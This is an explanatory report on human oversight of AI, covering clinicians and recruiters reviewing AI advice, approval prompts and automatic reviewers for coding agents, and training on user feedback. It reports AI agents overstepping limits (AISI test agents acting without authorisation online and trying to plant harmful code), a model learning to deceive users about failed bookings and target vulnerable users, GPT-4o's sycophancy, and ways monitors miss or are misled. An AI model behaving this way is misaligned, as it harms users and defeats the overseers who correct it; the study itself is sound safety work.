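Some reviewers do tell good advice from bad. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI's opinion. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. The endoscopists gained more accuracy from good advice than they lost to bad advice, and they performed better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. Everyone did the unaided session first, so practice might explain a little of the gain.

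Caseworkers have also corrected an AI's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could also consult the details of the call and the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score.

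Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), an AI system identified all 100 severe cases of a narrowed heart valve. Five cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more accurately with its help than without it, although they agreed with each other more and worked faster.

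### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory system

A reviewer may disagree with a system for bad reasons as well as good ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well a job applicant would work or how much a borrower would return. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

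Each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some saw recommendations from a fair model, some saw recommendations from a generic model, and some saw none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, though they followed neither closely. Even when the model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored the grades. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

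Even this small influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic one they favoured men. The generic models also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it does better, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected plenty of advice but did not single out the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, the conflict of duties that Sterz and colleagues warned about. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

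The experiment was artificial because the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and the "job" was mental arithmetic. People may rely more on AI in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations.

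### Doctors with a failing heart-sound classifier

A system can also start to fail after months of good performance, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. Schlicker and colleagues simulated such a failure in a randomised trial published in November 2026. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations to be less accurate in each successive block of ten recordings.

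| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, below that of people answering alone |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, below that of people answering alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the participants made the AI's results worse. They must have wrongly overridden at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations, and more if they rejected any of the incorrect ones. From the second block onwards, they removed more errors than they added. The AI error rate at which they would break even therefore lay between 10% and 40%.

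But they would have done better in the later blocks without any AI. Half of the participants gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly across the four blocks, although the participants' confidence in them did. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants blamed themselves, not the system, for the growing disagreement.

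Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it. In the last block, the researchers had paired the sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

A real failure would probably be less extreme than a fall to zero. A doctor in a clinic would also know more about the patient than she could learn from a recording, though she would be busier. The trial was small, but it directly tested whether medically trained people notice a failing tool, and most of the participants did not notice.

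### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Catching errors also depends on skill, and a reviewer who relies on AI gets less practice. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her time relied on skills they had gained while running plants by hand, and that their successors would never gain those skills.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

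If the AI caused the fall, experienced doctors can lose part of their skill within months. But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades.

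Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to train them on a simulator. A clinic could reserve some procedures for unaided work and track each doctor's results. This protects the doctors' skill, but if the AI finds more adenomas than they do, they will miss growths in some of the patients they examine without it.

### Reviewing a system that is better than the reviewer

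In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that starts with a little information about a patient, chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, and decides when it has enough information to give a diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

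Suppose that one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses in the hard cases. To make the calculation simple, suppose also that she is as likely to be right when the system is wrong as when it is right, and that she insists on her own diagnosis whenever she is right. She then corrects 36% of its errors. Since *p* is 17%, she reduces errors only if

f < (0.17 × 0.36) / 0.83 = 7.4%

Working alone, she would misdiagnose 64% of the cases that the system gets right. To keep *f* below 7.4%, she has to defer to the system in almost nine-tenths of those disagreements, while never deferring when she is right. She may not be able to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The simplifying assumption is also generous, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for her too.

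A physician can therefore do more good by checking information the system lacks or cannot observe than by repeating the diagnosis and comparing answers, which adds little. The cases in the study were simulations, so the system received the findings it requested. In a hospital, somebody has to examine the patient, and a test result may belong to another patient. The physician can also ask whether the patient wants the proposed treatment. These checks need different skills from diagnosis, and a hospital that relies on them should measure how well its staff carry them out.

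Current systems may be better than these older comparisons suggest. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. The summary still recommends using such models only for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

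### Which remedies have evidence behind them

If reviewers anchor on the AI's answer, it should help to have them commit to their own before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that this and similar methods reduced overreliance, although people disliked the methods that worked best. In the heart-sound trial, however, answering first did not help overall. In the last block, people who answered first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first.

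Doctors' first answers may still be useful to the hospital. In the trial, these answers stayed steady while the AI deteriorated, so comparing the two would have shown a sharp rise in disagreement, even if no individual doctor had noticed the fault. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients. Deciding first may protect doctors' skills too, but it takes extra time.

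In the 106 experiments, displaying the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Reverberi's endoscopists may be an exception. The AI's opinion could change between video frames, and they seem to have used signs like this to judge how reliable it was in each case. A confidence percentage that is nearly always high would be much less useful for that.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 gave people the correct answer after each case. When people had both this feedback and an explanation, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the margin of error includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better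 of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied the feedback to test its effect, so other differences between them could explain these results.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Researchers also reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations. Many professionals get no such feedback, since a recruiter, for example, rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

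The reason to send only some cases to people follows from the break-even formula. Suppose the AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and it can pick out 100 uncertain cases that contain 25 of those errors. As before, the reviewer catches half of the errors and overrides 2% of the right answers.

| Cases reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| All 1,000 | about 39 |
| Only the 100 uncertain ones | about 29 |

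Reviewing every case barely reduces the number of errors, because the errors the reviewer adds to the 900 easy cases offset nearly all her corrections elsewhere. Reviewing only a tenth of the cases removes a quarter of the errors, and may also keep her more alert, since one in four of the outputs she sees is wrong.

Direct evidence for dividing the work between people and AI in advance is limited but favourable. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than others, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments may have differed in other ways.

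*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial of 15,965 patients in which software read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The software identified patients who needed attention, and the doctors decided what to do rather than approving decisions made by the software.

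As with the classifiers trained on AI labels, selective review misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which are 15 of the 40 in this example. A hospital could also review a random sample of the 900 confident cases, but a sample of 50 would contain fewer than one error on average. The hospital would therefore need to collect results for a long time to tell whether the system was getting worse.

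## Does asking users to approve an agent's actions prevent harm?

A radiologist can ignore an AI's suggestion, and nothing happens to the patient until she decides. An agent takes actions itself, such as changing files or sending messages, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone sees them. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which makes the agent wait for the user's permission before it acts.

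### What happens when an agent asks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files without asking. In its manual mode, it must ask before it edits a file or runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start programs, delete files or contact other machines. The prompt shows the exact command, a short description such as "Run the test suite" and a few options. If the user chooses "yes", the command runs. If she chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code also saves a rule that allows similar commands in later sessions on that project, though for file edits the permission ends with the session. If she chooses "no", the agent stops, unless she adds a comment explaining why, in which case it takes the comment into account and continues.

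OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. A policy also sets when Codex must ask the user for approval, for example before it acts outside the sandbox. For agents that operate a web browser or a whole desktop, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan first, asking again before irreversible or ambiguous steps, and letting the user pause the agent or take over.

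Suppose a developer at the bank asks Claude Code to change the dispute deadline in the chatbot's code from 60 days to 30, test the change and upload it. The work might go like this:

| Step | If she approves each action once | If she chooses "don't ask again" for edits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for "60 days" | No prompt | No prompt |
| Read the three files that contain it | No prompt | No prompt |
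| Correct the first file | Prompt | Prompt |
| Correct the second file | Prompt | No prompt |
| Run the tests, one of which fails | Prompt | Prompt |
| Correct the third file | Prompt | No prompt |
| Run the tests again | Prompt | No prompt |
| Record the change in the project's history | Prompt | Prompt |
| Upload it to the code that colleagues share | Prompt | Prompt |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** |

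The upload is the step most likely to affect other people, but its prompt comes last and looks much like the six before it. A user who ran ten such tasks a day would answer 70 prompts.

An approval prompt may show a command without making its effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect clear. The reports are all of failures, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented one.

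The developer also wants to finish the correction while she is supposed to be protecting the bank from harmful commands. Reading a prompt carefully delays the correction, and refusing one may stop it altogether. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt agents. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands are probably rarer than misunderstandings, but the answers suggest that users watch an agent mainly to get their work done.

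### How often users say yes

Users approve almost every action an agent asks them about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active users of the command-line version have a saved rule that lets the agent run nearly any program without asking.

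Users who approve almost every request may still be reading carefully, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode. An automatic reviewer checked them instead and rejected 7. A person doing this job would have had to read about 100 requests for each one worth rejecting, and attention tends to fade when problems are that rare.

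To test whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

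This is the best available evidence that prompts fail, but it probably makes users look somewhat worse than they are. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures while arguing for an automatic reviewer that it sells as part of the product. Even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

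### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found two trends among Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

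Anthropic concludes that experienced users may have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than giving up oversight. In the terms used earlier, this would be a move from being in the loop to being on it. Some independent evidence supports this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results.

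But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more vigilance. Users who have turned off approval prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the increase may be corrections they would otherwise have made by refusing a prompt. New and experienced users may also differ because people who dislike working with agents stop using them and never become experienced. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have needed to intervene less, been watching less, or both.

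Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other precautions. These developers were more likely to approve actions without close review when the agent asked for approval, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none), and heavier use explained little of this gap. All these figures are self-reported.

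Each reading is probably true of different mistakes. A user watching an agent can notice within a minute that it is rewriting the wrong file, and stop it. She is much less likely to stop a single command that deletes a database, because the command can finish before she reads it. A good test would plant such a command in sessions where experienced users are only watching, and count how many interrupt in time.

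### The argument that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse the longer people supervise agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and files faster than anyone can review them, and asks for approval so often that the user stops paying attention. Because the agent does the work, she gradually loses the skill she needs to judge it. If the developer then treats her hasty approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, later models may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve.

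The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, and the tester experiment fits the claim about fatigue. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and on some developers' first-hand accounts. It is reasonable to expect the same loss in people who supervise agents, but none of these researchers followed such people for years. The last step is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. Wen and colleagues' experiments make it plausible, since training on hurried judgements made wrong answers more convincing, but the participants were judging answers, not approving actions.

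Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to change how people supervise agents. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions so that users can review them together, and leave routine checks to software. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. They could also ensure that the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from it. To check whether reviewers are still alert, deployers could plant known errors, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

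Most of these proposals come from research on other systems, and few have been tested directly with agents. In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not make participants more accurate overall. Planting errors seems the most useful first step, because it would show whether any of the other measures worked.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the increase in interruptions could be a form of adaptation.

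Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that no interface can make up for an overlong shift. The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such agents depend on future advances, while people are using agents now. They also doubt that training on users' ratings will produce well-aligned agents, because users often prefer fluent, confident answers that make them less sceptical.

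A stronger objection is that software may be better than people at checking individual commands. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, but only to supplement human review.

### What a reviewer outside the task can do

People who are better placed than the user can still stop an agent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which the British institute gave AI agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer, who was not involved in the test, rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

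The maintainer had several advantages over a user facing an approval prompt. The agent was not working for the maintainer, so refusing its code did not delay anything the maintainer wanted. The maintainer knew the project and could examine the code itself instead of a one-line description. The code also could not enter the project until somebody accepted it, so doing nothing was safe. AISI's staff, by contrast, discovered the activity about three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering it.

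One success doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer reviewing hundreds of AI-written contributions a week would probably tire, as users do.

### Alternatives to approving every step

The simplest change is to ask less often. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, asking only about irreversible actions would produce about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions, compared with 720 in OpenAI's snapshot. The comparison is rough because the products differ and an AI model made the estimate. Dangerous actions are also hard to list in advance. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an account of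 the coding tool Cursor, that the same command can be harmless in one situation and unacceptable in another.

Users may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take an action, but 39% of the plans it proposes. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though many of the rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

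Users can also set limits beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

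| | Approve every action | Automatic review, then prompts | Rules set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action. People who would have refused some actions had already chosen "never", which may partly explain the high approval rate but cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since the actions were not necessarily harmful.

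A sandbox is a stronger limit because it does not depend on the user's answer at the time. But if it blocks too much ordinary work, people get around it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. In the tester experiment, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so the reviewer and testers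 together would have stopped just under 90%.

The reviewer did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give permission to overwrite its history. Only the user knows for certain what she meant, which is a good reason to ask her. Trębacz and colleagues add that their own reviewer can be misled, and would not reliably stop a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions.

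In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on most of its individual and team plans. It reported that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the type of review. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

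Finally, a deployer can make mistakes easy to reverse. Programmers keep a history of their files, so Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check. But someone has to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and nobody can take back a leaked password or a sent email. The bank could let its agent edit and test code freely in a sandbox with no access to customer data, and have it ask for approval once, before the upload. That prompt should show the changed lines, including the 60 that became 30, and it could go to a colleague who isn't waiting for the task to finish.

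## What happens when users' reactions are used to change a model?

A user who corrects a wrong deadline or refuses to let an agent upload something changes one case. Her reaction can affect other people's cases only if the developer collects it and uses it to train the model or to choose between versions. She is then doing part of a trainer's job. Unlike a paid trainer, she has no instructions and nobody checks her ratings, but she knows what she was asking for and may later find out whether the answer worked.

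### What each kind of reaction measures

| Channel | What the developer learns | Satisfaction or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked or disliked an answer enough to click | Satisfaction; harm only if the user has noticed it |
| Choice between two answers | Which one the user prefers | Satisfaction; both answers may be harmful |
| Comparison test between versions | Which version people rate higher, use more or return to | Satisfaction and habit, unless the developer also counts harmful outcomes |
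| Complaint or written correction | What went wrong, in the user's view | Often harm, but not how common it is |
| Public report | What went wrong, with evidence that outsiders can examine | Often harm, but mostly the striking cases |

The bank's customer may well give the chatbot's 60-day answer a thumbs-up because it is good news. She discovers the mistake when the bank rejects her dispute on day 45, and by then she is unlikely to change her rating.

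An A/B test randomly gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested chatbot characters this way on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version typically got 10% of the traffic for a week. Of the eight versions Meta deployed after the public launch, seven increased both the share of people who engaged with the characters and how much they engaged. These results don't show whether the extra use was good for people. A week is also too short to detect later effects, such as a customer missing a deadline a month afterwards.

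Only a small minority of users click reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart, or "Love" reaction. The hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations and farewells, so they would be little help in judging whether a chatbot gets bank deadlines right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

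About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, in April 2025. The fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.

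Before the launch, the model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no release test for it. Those responsible for the launch therefore had to weigh good test results against a few colleagues' impressions, and they went ahead because users had liked the model.

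OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising foolish plans and, in one case, congratulating someone for giving up medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

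| Role | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers, including users who clicked | One answer or conversation at a time | Supplied the ratings behind the rewards |
| Explainers (test staff and expert testers) | Good scores, and a model that felt slightly off | Reported both, but had no measure of sycophancy |
| Governors (those who approved the launch) | Test scores, A/B results and the testers' doubts | Launched the update, then withdrew it within days |
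| Users | Pleasant answers in the A/B test, then flattery on a large scale | Approved of it at first, then complained publicly |

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. In the second, it called the launch "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

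Later reporting suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI described when it said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of that investigation, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. If the investigation is right, a formal test might have changed little, because the company already had the warning and gave more weight to users' approval.

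Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a version whose training left out only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. Experiments give a better idea of what such a signal can do.

### What a model can learn from approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users who rated its answers in repeated rounds of training.

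The researchers first assumed that harmful answers could win over every user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to take drugs or steal if they wanted to hear that. It also told people it had booked their flights when the booking had failed, because they couldn't see the error message.

In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users contained hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful behaviour while giving almost everyone else proper advice.

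Some arithmetic shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose that vulnerable users make up a share *s* of all users, and that harmful answers raise approval by *g* among them and lower it by *l* among everyone else. A model that treats everyone alike gains approval only if

s × g > (1 − s) × l

If *s* is 2%, *g* must be more than 49 times *l* for overall approval to rise. But a model that can recognise vulnerable users gains s × g in overall approval and loses none from other users. If vulnerable users' approval rises from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which a release committee would see as a slight improvement.

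Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. Instead of lying about bookings, the model talked users out of them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no worse than the original's.

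This is early evidence from small models and invented users, so it doesn't show how often real people reward harmful answers. Meta's experiment with real users found milder effects. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

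| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, since people often leave one when they finish a conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase amounted to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. According to the paper's introduction, the increase was achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in the detailed results. Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone rather than manipulation, though they looked for changes mainly by reading samples and measuring sentiment.

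Meta's later work on chatbot characters relied less on clicks. Nie and colleagues found that users' signals were noisy even after filtering, so they used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used those predictions only to select training examples. The reward model scored their twelfth version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, but engagement fell by 2.9% when real people used the new version. They now treat a win rate above 65% in such comparisons as a warning that the chatbot has learned to score well with the reward model instead of appealing to people.

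People also tend to prefer flattery when they talk about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

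### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, so that the researchers didn't have to read them. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or leave their personal decisions to the AI, as when a user sends a partner only messages the chatbot has written.

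Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together reached about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

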